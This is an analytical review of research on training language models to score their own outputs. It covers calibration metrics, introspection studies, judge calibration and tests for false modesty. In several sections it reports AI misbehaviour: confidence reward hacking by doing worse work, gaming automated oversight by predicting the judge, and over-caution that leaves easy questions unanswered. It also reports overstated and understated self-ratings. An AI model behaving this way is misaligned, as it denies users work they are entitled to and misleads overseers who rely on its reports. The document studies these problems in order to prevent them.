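Training on just 160 prompts required GPT-5.4 to score about 19,000 answers, because the model went through the prompts 15 times and wrote eight answers to each prompt on every pass. Collecting that many scores is cheap when the judge is a model, but a developer who wanted a model to predict magazine editors' ratings could not easily get 19,000 ratings from them.

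The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones matter. In the table below, quality (q) is the judge's average score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | Quality on HelpSteer2 | Agreement on HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.644 | 0.632 |
| Full SEE | 0.704 | 0.731 |
| No reinforcement learning | 0.642 | 0.696 |
| Random selection of examples for distillation | 0.688 | 0.707 |
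| Distillation loss on the whole response | 0.652 | 0.674 |

Distillation alone, without reinforcement learning, provided about two thirds of the gain in agreement on HelpSteer2 without making the answers any better. This version is the most informative because better answers can't explain its gain. If a model always gives itself high scores, its self-ratings can become more accurate just because its answers improve.

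Although distillation trained only the score tokens, on its own it still reduced answer quality on the other three sets of prompts by 0.08 to 0.10 compared with the untrained model, for example from 0.560 to 0.464 on WildBench. The same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) produce both the scores and the answers, so training the scores can also change the answers. In the full method, reinforcement learning made up for the lost quality.

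Two examples from the paper show why it helps to look at answers and ratings separately. Before training, the model wrongly called the AK-47 a bullpup rifle, a design with the magazine behind the trigger. It gave itself 8 for both helpfulness and correctness, but the judge gave it 2 and 1. After training, it described the rifle correctly and again gave itself 8, so only the answer had changed. The other example is better evidence of a change in self-rating. When asked why the flashcard program Anki kept closing, the untrained model rated its answer 8 for helpfulness, while the judge rated it 2. After training, the model wrote a mediocre answer that both it and the judge rated 5.

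### Why closeness to a judge is not calibration

The paper calls (1 − MAE/9)² "calibration", but this formula measures only the size of the errors, so a self-score two points too high counts the same as one two points too low. The paper gives no average signed error, so its results can't show whether SEE's remaining errors are mostly overstatements, or whether the training causes understatement.

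A model that can't tell good answers from bad can also get a high agreement score. If half of a judge's scores are 6 and half are 8, a model that always says 7 is always off by one point and scores (8/9)² = 0.79, higher than SEE's 0.731. SEE probably did learn to tell answers apart, because its agreement held up for answers that the judge scored very high or very low, where a constant rating would agree poorly. Reporting the correlation between self-scores and judge scores would show whether it did.

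The claim that the ability exists before training needs the same caution. On HelpSteer2, the judge's score was among the untrained model's five most probable digits 77% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing five of the ten digits at random. But a judge doesn't use all ten digits equally often, so a model could easily beat 50% without reading the answer by always ranking the five most common scores first.

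A further problem is that the reward doesn't favour calibrated ratings. Suppose a model expects the judge to give an answer 8 on every attribute with probability 60%, and 3 on every attribute with probability 40%. The judge's average would be 6. If the model reports 6, its expected agreement is

0.6 × (1 − 2/9)² + 0.4 × (1 − 3/9)² = 0.54

If it reports 8, its expected agreement is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (1 − 5/9)² = 0.68

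The reward therefore trains the model to report 8 for answers that average 6. If the probabilities were reversed, the model would maximize its expected reward by reporting 3 for answers that average 5. The researchers chose the square to put more pressure on large errors, but each additional point of error lowers the reward by less than the one before. With minus the squared error as the agreement term, the model would maximize its expected reward by reporting the average.

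Distillation partly avoids this problem because it trains the model's probabilities for all ten digits. If a model puts 60% on 8 and 40% on 3, a developer could use the expected score, 6, as the self-rating. But SEE deliberately trains on more extreme scores than the judge normally gives, so these probabilities would need to be corrected to be calibrated.

The self-scores also can't be calibrated to all three judges at once. GPT-5.4 gave SEE's HelpSteer2 answers an average of about 6.3 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, while Claude gave the same answers about 5.4. Self-scores that matched GPT-5.4's average would be about 0.9 points too high by Claude's standards.

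All three judges were language models, and they may share tastes that human readers don't. The judge could see other answers to the same prompt that people had already scored, so some human judgment entered the process, but nobody compared the trained self-scores with new human ratings. The researchers also trained each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs. Because the ranking was consistent across judges and two model families, luck is unlikely to explain the overall improvement, but it could explain the smaller differences between versions.

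### Could the training make the work predictable?

SEE's reward can favour predictable work over better work, as a reward of the rating minus the squared error would. The answer in the example above has an average score of 6, but the judge may give it an 8 or a 3. Even with the best self-score, it earns

0.7 × 6/9 + 0.3 × 0.68 = 0.67

A duller answer that is certain to get 5 on every attribute earns

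0.7 × 5/9 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.69

The model would therefore do better to write the duller answer, even though it is one point worse on average. This case is extreme because all five of the judge's scores rise or fall together. The effect is smaller when errors on some attributes are unrelated to errors on others.

The results show no loss of average quality. When GPT-5.4 compared answers from before and after training, it chose SEE's answers in 52% to 59% of cases across three sets of prompts, counting ties as half. But a model could improve on average while producing fewer of the unusual answers that a judge might rate very high or very low. The paper doesn't report how varied the answers were, and none of its ablations removed the accuracy term while keeping the reward for quality. For stories, a useful test would be to train two copies of a model, one with that term and one without, then compare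 how varied their stories are and how much readers disagree about them.

In SEE's reinforcement learning phase, the accuracy of the self-scores affects training on the whole response, including the answer. A developer could also remove most of the incentive to choose answers that are easier to rate by having accuracy affect training only on the score tokens. Training on the scores could still influence the writing somewhat, because the same weights produce both.

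Even with this change, a model that can predict an evaluator's scores would have more information about how to earn high scores, including which faults the evaluator overlooks. The researchers acknowledge the risk that SEE could help a model game automated oversight.

### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

RLCR's weaker results on unfamiliar questions suggest that a model may learn something narrower than how to recognise its own mistakes. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained each of ten open models to predict its own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. They measured accuracy on each question as the probability that the model gave to the right option.

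Before training, the models' stated estimates were almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of training. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of training, because the untrained models wrote out a number, while the trained models' estimates came from a small added component that reads their internal activity.

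The researchers then compared the trained estimates with the consistency of each model's answers:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always chooses the same one. A model that gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others has a consistency of 0.88, but its accuracy is 1% if the favoured option is wrong.

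On medical topics held out from training, the estimates of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It gave high estimates for many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. But when models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their estimates again correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy.

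Yax and colleagues infer that the models learned how well they do on particular kinds of questions and also learned to detect how settled their answer was. The second skill works on any subject but can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. The models were small and answered without written reasoning, so larger models that reason at length may learn more.

A story has no list of options, so this measure of consistency doesn't apply to it directly. The closest equivalent may be how stable a model's ratings are when it rates the same story repeatedly. A model may give a story an 8 every time, but the editors may still dislike it. A model trained on ratings of everyday questions and answers might predict similar ratings well but fall back on its own existing preferences when it rates a novel. SEE's gains on three other sets of prompts show some transfer, but only to other requests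 for an assistant's help.

### Comparing self-ratings with an outside reader

A model could rate its own work accurately without using anything that only it knows. For example, it might learn that long, well-organised answers get high scores and then look for those features in its own answer, which another reader could also do.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise this problem for experiments that seem to show models observing their own internal states. They argue that introspection requires privileged access, meaning that a model's report must use internal information that nobody could recover from the input text. In one earlier experiment, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' internal activity. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers using only the input text predicted the labels at least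 as well as the models did. In a related test, they derived the activity-based labels from randomly shuffled categories, so that the labels no longer matched the meaning of the text. The models' accuracy then fell almost to what they would have achieved by always choosing the more common label.

Besides privileged access, they also require the model to represent its internal states as its own, not merely be affected by them. A user who wants an accurate rating doesn't need to know whether the model does this. But it does matter whether the model has useful private information about its work, because otherwise a separate rater could do the job.

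Evidence on whether models can accurately report on themselves is mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers inserted a concept into a model's internal activity, the model sometimes noticed, which the paper calls a limited form of introspective awareness. When Singh and colleagues repeated this kind of test on open models, some also reported an inserted thought when the only change was an unusual prompt. In an experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same records of that behaviour. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which models' judgments about grammar matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) notes that similarity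 between models largely explained the apparent advantage of self-reports in such judgments.

Experiments on predicting whether an answer is correct also give little support to privileged access. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), a predictor trained on many models' answers predicted correctness better than models trained to predict only their own correctness, and it was no worse at judging other models' answers than its own. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests for privileged knowledge by comparing predictions based on a model's own internal activity with the best predictions based on another model's.

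RLCR's second model is a partial test of the same kind. On HotpotQA, it was nearly as good as self-reported confidence, with an AUROC of 0.66 compared with 0.69. After training on maths, it did better than RLCR (0.78 compared with 0.67), although RLCR matched it after an additional stage of supervised training. On unfamiliar subjects, the RLCR model's own confidence was more informative than the second model's. However, the two models rated different work, because the second model judged the ordinarily trained model's answers.

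A fairer test for open-ended work would have two models, A and B, write answers to the same prompts. Both would then train on the same judge scores and predict the scores of new answers by both models. If e(B, A) is B's average error when it predicts the scores of A's answers, and the other terms follow the same pattern, the advantage of being the author is

½ × [e(B, A) − e(A, A) + e(A, B) − e(B, B)]

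| | Error on A's answers | Error on B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions by A | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Predictions by B | 1.5 | 1.6 |

In this hypothetical case, A predicts the scores of both its own answers and B's answers better than B does, by 0.2 points each. The formula gives zero because A is just the better predictor. If B's error on its own answers were 1.2, the advantage of being the author would be 0.2 points. The advantage could also be negative if each model's taste made it overrate its own work.

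The researchers could then repeat the test with a new copy of the model that sees only the prompt and the finished answer. If the copy does as well as the original, the original's memory of writing the answer isn't helping. If the copy does worse, the original may be using something from its reasoning, such as a doubt it had about a fact but left out of the answer.

SEE doesn't report an outside reader of this kind, so its self-scores may contain only what another model could learn from the text. If an outside reader is as accurate, a developer may prefer it, because training it can't change how the original model writes. A self-rating would still take less compute when a user asks for one, because it doesn't need a second model.

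### Training better judges to learn from

A model trained to predict a judge's scores for its own work will inherit the judge's errors, so better judges would help. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training judge models to predict what share of raters would prefer one answer to another. With a squared-error penalty, one vote per pair is enough, because the probability that a randomly chosen rater votes for an answer equals the share of raters who prefer it.

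Li and colleagues compared two ways of using 50,000 votes to train judges. Judges trained with reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one vote each did better than judges trained with supervised learning on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. For Gemma-2-9B, the mean squared error against the actual vote shares fell from 0.126 before training to 0.076 with reinforcement learning and 0.097 with supervised learning. The researchers credit the greater variety of pairs, but the training methods also differed, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

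A simpler method, rescaling the untrained judge's probabilities with a single number, gave a calibration error of 0.083, slightly better than the 0.088 from reinforcement learning. But rescaling can't change which answer the judge picks. The rescaled judge agreed with the majority on 81% of pairs, compared with 87% for the trained judge.

The votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing different characters, not from people. In a separate test with three human annotators for each pair, the trained Gemma model agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with a published figure of 66% for GPT-4. This suggests that the training carried over to people's choices between answers, but the test didn't measure whether 70% of people prefer an answer when the model predicts 70%. The same method could train a model to predict how often readers would prefer its own story, if those readers cast the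 votes.

A judge also has to stay calibrated while the model that learns from it changes. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested this with a judge that estimates the probability that a maths answer is right without seeing the answer key. They first corrected its probabilities using 1,024 answers that other models had written:

corrected p = σ(1.036 × ln(p / (1 − p)) − 0.556)

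For instance, the correction lowers a raw estimate of 80% to 71%. The corrected probability then served as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B. The table gives the small model's accuracy on 500 problems.

| Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge, corrected in the same way | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

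The calibrated judge was almost exactly as useful for training as the answer key. During training, its calibration error on the small model's own answers was 0.074, about half that of an ordinary judge built on the same underlying model (0.141). It is less clear that better calibration made it more useful. The 1.3-point difference between the two judges could be due to chance, and Agnihotri and Kapoor, whose company built the calibrated judge, trained with each reward only once.

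The correction failed on problems that the small model usually got wrong. The judge gave answers to those problems an average probability of 28% of being right, but only 17% were. In a separate check on code, answers that the judge rated above 90% passed only 74% of the time. A new correction based on 100 code examples reduced the judge's calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

A developer could similarly correct a judge's scores for stories, using about a hundred ratings from the intended readers, before training a model to predict those scores for its own stories. A judge that works for short stories may need a new correction for poems, and another when the model's writing changes. Stories that the judge scores equally would still have equal scores after the correction.

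## Tests for understatement and false modesty

Training a model to stop overclaiming could make it undersell its work, especially if the training penalizes overstatement more than understatement. This would also mislead users, who may throw away a story that the model rates 4 but editors would rate 7. The risk is greater if models already undersell their work.

### Claims about knowledge and ability

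Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared what models know with what they claim to know in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*. They collected 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as inflation in June 2023 or Intel's share price at the end of a given month. A model was first asked to pick the right value from three or four candidates. In a separate prompt, it chose again from a list where each value appeared twice, once with "I know this value" and once with an admission of guessing. The researchers measured knowledge on 1,340 of the facts, leaving out those a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value.

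GPT-5 answered 76% of these 1,340 questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. The two percentages cover different sets of facts, and the 76% includes lucky guesses, since random choice would get about 27% right. The published figures imply that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the 1,340 facts. If it guessed at random whenever it did not know the answer, it knew about 67% of them, because 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.27 ≈ 0.76. The table makes the same two adjustments for the other large models.

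| Model | Correct | Estimated share known | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it denies knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 67% | 45% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 37% | 36% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 32% | 29% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 22% | 52% | 58% | 29% |

After these adjustments, only GPT-5 clearly claims to know too little. DeepSeek claims to know roughly the right number of facts, but often the wrong ones. Llama and two small Qwen models claim to know too many. On the full set of 1,340 questions, the Qwen models claimed to know roughly 70% of the answers and got 36% to 37% right.

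Even GPT-5's gap may not be false modesty, because GPT-5 may say "I know this value" only when it is nearly certain. The claim is yes-or-no with no stated threshold, and GPT-5 was right 95% of the time when it made it. But among the facts it denied knowing, it was right on about 75% of those from the period it had knowledge of and 33% of later ones. Stating its confidence as a percentage would have shown this difference.

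GPT-5's denials also depended on the wording of the request. When Qian and colleagues asked it for a prediction and told it to answer as if the date were just before the event, its claims of knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy barely changed (76% and 75%). GPT-5 was following an instruction to play a part, but the result shows that a model can make more modest statements without any change in its knowledge. The multiple-choice format may matter too. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* reports that models are overconfident on reasoning questions, especially when they must write a short answer, and suggests that a list of options may make them more aware of not knowing.

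Newer models also seem to underestimate their general ability. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, December 2026) reports quick experiments in which models estimated their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines many benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). Recent models guessed too low, and Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates. Without the system prompt that normally identifies them, the models knew their model family but not their version.

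A low estimate is understandable in that position, because a model's training data ends before its release and the benchmark results in it describe older and usually weaker systems. Variengien suspects that models base their view of themselves more on such outside evidence than on their own behaviour. The models barely changed their estimates when given web access and the means to run code, which is harder to excuse because they could then test themselves. Most of the changes came from models working out when their knowledge ended and inferring that they must be a later model. If the tests were informative, the models were ignoring evidence they had.

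The results reverse when models predict whether they will succeed at a particular task. *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that every model tested was overconfident, and that several became more so as they worked through multi-step tasks. According to a later version, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, this overconfidence led the models to make poor decisions. A model can therefore rank itself too low among AI systems and still expect to complete a task that it will fail.

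None of these studies tested how models judge the quality of a particular piece of work. In the self-preference experiments, some models rated their own answers lower than other judges did, but a strict standard or poor judgment can produce the same result as false modesty.

### When training for caution goes too far

Researchers usually measure over-caution by comparing a model with itself before training, a method that dates from research on honesty training in late 2023. Suppose a model could answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly before training, and afterwards it declines 60 of those and 320 of the other 400. It has become over-cautious on 10% of the questions it could answer and usefully cautious on 80% of those it could not. Both figures are necessary because a model that declines everything scores 100% on useful caution.

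*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) distinguishes between restraint, unhedged false statements, and how well confidence matches accuracy. The model cannot know the answers to the paper's questions, which cover things such as an event after its training data ends or a figure withheld from a document. Declining is the right response to all of them, so a test for over-caution also needs questions the model can answer.

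Training can produce extreme over-caution even when the reward looks sensible. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied a common rule that gives one point for a right answer, subtracts a fixed penalty for a wrong one, and gives nothing for declining. If a wrong answer loses 4.5 points, an ideal optimiser answers whenever its chance of being right exceeds 4.5/5.5, or 82%.

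Trained models can end up declining to answer almost every question. Take a model that is right 90% of the time on half of its questions and 20% of the time on the rest, where a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 4.5. Each answer earns an average of 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45 points in the first half and 0.2 − 3.6 = −3.4 in the second. If the model has only one general tendency to answer, weakening it raises the average reward but also makes the model decline more of the questions it usually gets right.

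The model then gets stuck. If it answers with probability P, the reward's pressure to change P is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is one half but only about 0.01 when P is 1%. Training of this kind usually includes a second term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward climbs from a negative number towards zero, so a developer watching it would see steady improvement.

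They confirmed this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control without rewards for the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%, so the penalties on hard questions had caused the model to stop answering easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter version stopped answering for roughly 6,000 steps and then partly recovered.

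The size of the penalty for wrong answers is also a poor guide to how cautious the trained model will be. Some popular training methods rescale rewards within each group of attempts at the same question. Che and colleagues show that once a model rarely answers, this rescaling makes a penalty of 4.5 points act like a penalty of one point. The confidence threshold for answering then falls from 82% to 50%, so a penalty meant to produce caution encourages the model to guess when its confidence is between those levels. Developers need to measure the trained model's caution rather than infer it from the reward.

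As a remedy, Che and colleagues propose removing the option to decline during training. The model always answers and reports a confidence. The reward combines a proper score for the confidence with a larger one for a correct answer, and the developer waits until deployment to set the confidence threshold for showing answers. With this method, the share of easy questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. The larger model reached 98% in a single run. However, the researchers read the confidence from the model's internal activity instead of having it write a number, and a program graded every answer. For stories, the equivalent would be to require a self-rating for each one and let the user decide how high a rating a story needs to be shown.

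### Worse work that justifies a low rating

A model can also make a modest rating accurate by doing worse work. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. One of their rewards gave a point for a right answer and subtracted twice the Brier score. A truthful model with a chance p of being right then earns

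p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

The average score from trying is negative whenever p, the model's chance of answering correctly, is below one half. A model with a 40% chance loses 0.08 points on average by trying, but nothing by answering "Unknown" with zero confidence.

Qwen2.5-3B behaved much as this predicts. On questions with some of the source paragraphs removed, its accuracy was 53% on the easy ones and 10% on the hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% after training for correctness alone. The relative loss was much larger on the hard questions. On one set of maths problems, accuracy fell to almost zero. Some answers were just "Unknown" with confidence 0. Such an answer has a signed error of zero, so a calibration test would not detect the problem. Anyone who trains self-ratings also has to check that the work has not become worse.

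Tan and colleagues also compared rewards under which reporting the true probability is always best, but overstatement and understatement are penalised differently. Under one such reward, a model with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.077 points by reporting 80% and 0.038 by reporting 40%. An ideal optimiser would still report 60%, but a real model makes mistakes, and this reward penalises them less when the report is too low. Across several small models and datasets, rewards that penalised overstatement more heavily generally left models less overconfident. On one set of maths problems, the reward described above produced a well-calibrated model, not an underconfident one. But it also reduced accuracy on another set, from 53% to 33% on the easiest problems, although in theory it gives a model no incentive to answer wrongly.

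Calibration training on factual questions could cause a different kind of understatement in creative work. Yax and colleagues found that models learn early in training to detect how settled an answer is, and only later to track accuracy. An unsettled answer to a factual question often means ignorance, but in fiction it may mean only that the prompt allows many good openings. A model that treated it as a sign of poor quality in both cases would underrate good stories because it could easily have written them differently. This is only a prediction, but a developer could check it by comparing self-ratings of stories before and after such training.

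### Modest wording and low scores

A user may notice the phrase "this is only a rough attempt" more than a number. But hedges such as "I think" are poor evidence of how reliable an answer is. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in two versions: a clear one and one missing a key detail, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" They recorded whether the models hedged without being asked to.

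The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40%, so a hedge carried some information. But the wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. When a question left out a detail and the models guessed it wrong, they hedged about as often as they did on wrong answers to clear questions. Sadi and colleagues had told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging.

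Training a model to hedge could make it sound humbler without making its reports more accurate. A model's confidence reports can also be accurate while its wording sounds too certain. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that reports 70% confidence on 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right, which is perfect calibration. If it words every reply as plain fact, users who read only the words will be misled by the 15 wrong answers. DeVilling argues that wording should vary with confidence, from direct statements above 90% to open doubt below 60%. The argument is philosophical, with no experiment, but the gap between a model's wording and its reported confidence is easy to measure.

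One group of readers could see only the model's comments on its story and guess the panel's score, as in the test proposed earlier for agents' summaries. If the panel and the model both score the story 7 but the readers guess 4, the model's scoring is calibrated but its comments understate the story's quality by 3 points. Training that corrected only the scores would not fix the comments.

### Why to group by self-rating

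A test for false modesty that checks whether the model underrated the stories a panel liked best will show understatement even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

Imagine 400 stories, half of which the panel scores 8 and half 4. The model cannot see these scores, but it has some sense of which stories are strong, and this signal is right 75% of the time. When the signal is favourable, the panel's expected score is

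0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7

When it is unfavourable, the expected score is 5. A calibrated model therefore reports 7 or 5, and the stories divide as follows.

| | Panel scores 8 | Panel scores 4 | Panel's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports 7 | 150 | 50 | 7 |
| Model reports 5 | 50 | 150 | 5 |
| Model's average report | 6.5 | 5.5 | |

The rows show perfect calibration, since stories rated 7 average 7 and stories rated 5 average 5. The model's uncertainty alone explains why, in the columns, its ratings average 1.5 points too low for strong stories and 1.5 points too high for weak ones. It gave 50 of the strong stories a 5 because its evidence about them was wrong, and it could not have known which 50 they were.

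The choice of stories can introduce the same mistake. A researcher who tests a model only on prizewinning stories has selected them by the judges' verdict, and will find "modesty" in any model that cannot predict the winners perfectly. A plot grouped by the judge's score, like the one in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, cannot show whether self-ratings are calibrated either. Qian and colleagues correctly grouped facts by whether GPT-5 said it knew them, and measured how often it was right about those it denied knowing.

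### Further checks for false modesty

The first check is the signed error at each level of self-rating, measured on stories chosen without regard to the panel's scores. A model that subtracted 2 from every honest rating in the example would report 5 and 3 for stories that average 7 and 5, giving a signed error of −2 in both groups. The groups need to be large enough for a precise estimate, because panel scores for stories with the same signal have a standard deviation of about 1.7. The standard error of the average is 0.35 points with 25 stories and 0.12 with 200.

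The next check is the spread of the ratings. A model that gave every story a 6 would pass the first check, but it would understate the quality of stories that deserve a 7 on its evidence. In the example, honest self-ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with the panel's scores, so their standard deviation should be half that of the panel's scores, or 1. If a model's ratings barely vary, a researcher can have it choose the better story from pairs of its own. If its choices predict the panel's preferences well, the model can detect differences that its ratings leave out. This suggests false modesty but doesn't prove it, because seeing two stories side by side can also make them easier to judge.

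The most direct test for false modesty uses strong work that the model has good reason to consider strong. The researcher must select this work based on the evidence available to the model, not the panel's verdict. If the researcher kept only stories that had both a favourable signal and a panel score of 8, a model's honest rating of 7 would look one point too low.

One way to control the evidence is to supply it. The researcher could show the model the opinion of an outside reader who is also right 75% of the time and whose mistakes are independent of the model's. If both signals are favourable, the odds that the story is strong are 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, and the calibrated rating rises from 7 to

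0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6

If the reader disagrees with the model's own signal, the rating should be 6. A model that keeps reporting 5 after two favourable signals is ignoring favourable evidence, as Variengien's models may have done after testing themselves. It might do this only because it is bad at combining evidence. To rule that out, the researcher can give it equally strong evidence about another author's stories. If it raises its ratings for those stories but not for its own, the understatement is specific to its own work.

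The researcher can also keep the story and evidence the same and change only the stakes, for instance by warning the model that users dislike boasting. If the rating falls from 7 to 5, the warning has lowered it without giving the model any new information about the story or the panel.

The last check is whether the ratings help someone make better decisions. Suppose an editor publishes every story with a self-rating above 6, and gains the panel's score minus 6 for each story published.

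| What the model reports | What the editor publishes | Average gain per story submitted | Gain if the editor learns to correct the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 5 (calibrated) | Stories rated 7 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 5 or 3 (too modest) | Nothing | 0 | +0.5 |
| 9 or 7 (inflated) | Everything | 0 | +0.5 |
| Always 6 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Here false modesty harms the editor as much as boasting does. An editor who learns that the ratings run two points low or high can correct for this, but if every story gets a 6, no correction can recover the missing information. In a real trial, researchers could randomly assign editors to work with or without the self-ratings, then compare the panel's scores for the stories each group published.
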